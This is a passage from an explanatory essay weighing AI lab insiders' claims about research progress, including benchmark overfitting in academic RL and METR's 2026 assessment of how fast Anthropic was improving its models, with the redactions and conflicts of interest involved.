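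These four had worked at different companies and had different interests, but they agreed that RL works on the tasks it trains on, so outsiders can believe that with some confidence. They have less reason to believe that the skills spread to other tasks, since Sutskever, another former insider, also thought models generalised badly. Whatever the labs privately know about this hasn't convinced everyone who has seen it.

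Douglas and Tworek also disagreed about dates. Douglas thought an AI office worker was almost certain by 2030. Tworek expected widespread automation of work over "the coming decades", but still thought society was not taking it seriously enough.

Agreement inside the labs can be misleading for another reason. Tworek compared the leading labs to makers of commercial aircraft, whose products look alike because they face the same economic pressures. A lab that explores something very different risks losing customers. He added that "100 researchers that think the same thing" are essentially one researcher.

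Nair had seen an entire field make this kind of mistake. During his doctorate at Berkeley, from about 2017 to 2022, academics working on RL thought they were making a great deal of progress. He later thought they had probably fitted their methods to the benchmarks. Each new method had more settings, and researchers gradually adjusted them until the scores improved. Everyone knew this could happen in a single paper, but it was harder to notice it happening to the whole community.

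### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR could compare some of the insiders' claims with internal data. As it prepared to go public, Anthropic invited METR to examine its records and interview its staff, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks on the assessment and held about 15 interviews. They examined benchmark scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and records of how Anthropic used AI. METR accepted free tokens but no payment. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its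 unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It based the published estimate on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Method | Speed of progress since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
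| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less closely fitted to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but said this was very uncertain. AI alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers reported "signs of life".

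Readers can't check most of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic told them it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

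The public therefore still has to trust someone, but being able to trust METR instead of a company that sells the models is an improvement. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

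The assessment supports the insiders on one important point. Well-informed outsiders had been too cautious, partly because they couldn't see recent unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, asked why so many people were surprised, since lab employees had been saying for some time that their private information pointed this way. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) By his account, METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Including those unreleased models raised Anthropic's figure from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

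Anthropic had even been a little too modest in public, so anyone who assumed that AI companies always exaggerate would have corrected its claim in the wrong direction. In August it said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company wrote that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A doubling would have crossed a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, so the company had a reason to prefer a number below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

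Staff estimates of their own productivity deserve less trust. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey of how much models helped its employees, citing the small sample, the wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by November, Anthropic staff were informally reporting that internal models made them about 12 times as productive.

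Cotra, who works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, reached a similar number from the published version. Progress comes from better methods as well as more computing power. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up 4 to 9 times, the square of the speed-up in methods. New ideas also get harder to find, so the figure today might be about 10.

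The match with the staff's figure of 12 is interesting but shouldn't count for much. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, and better methods account for between half and two-thirds of it, methods would need to improve 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast. Squaring that gives a labour speed-up of around three, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The staff would then be overestimating their productivity several-fold.

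The insiders' best result therefore concerns the pace of their own research on well-specified tasks, which they are unusually well placed to observe. The result makes it more plausible that the labs will keep improving their methods quickly, but it is only weak evidence about work in a claims department, where many tasks are poorly specified and the people who understand them don't work at Anthropic. To check the forecast about office work in the same way, an evaluator would need to put an unreleased agent in a few ordinary offices for several months and let the people who normally do the work decide whether it had learned the job.
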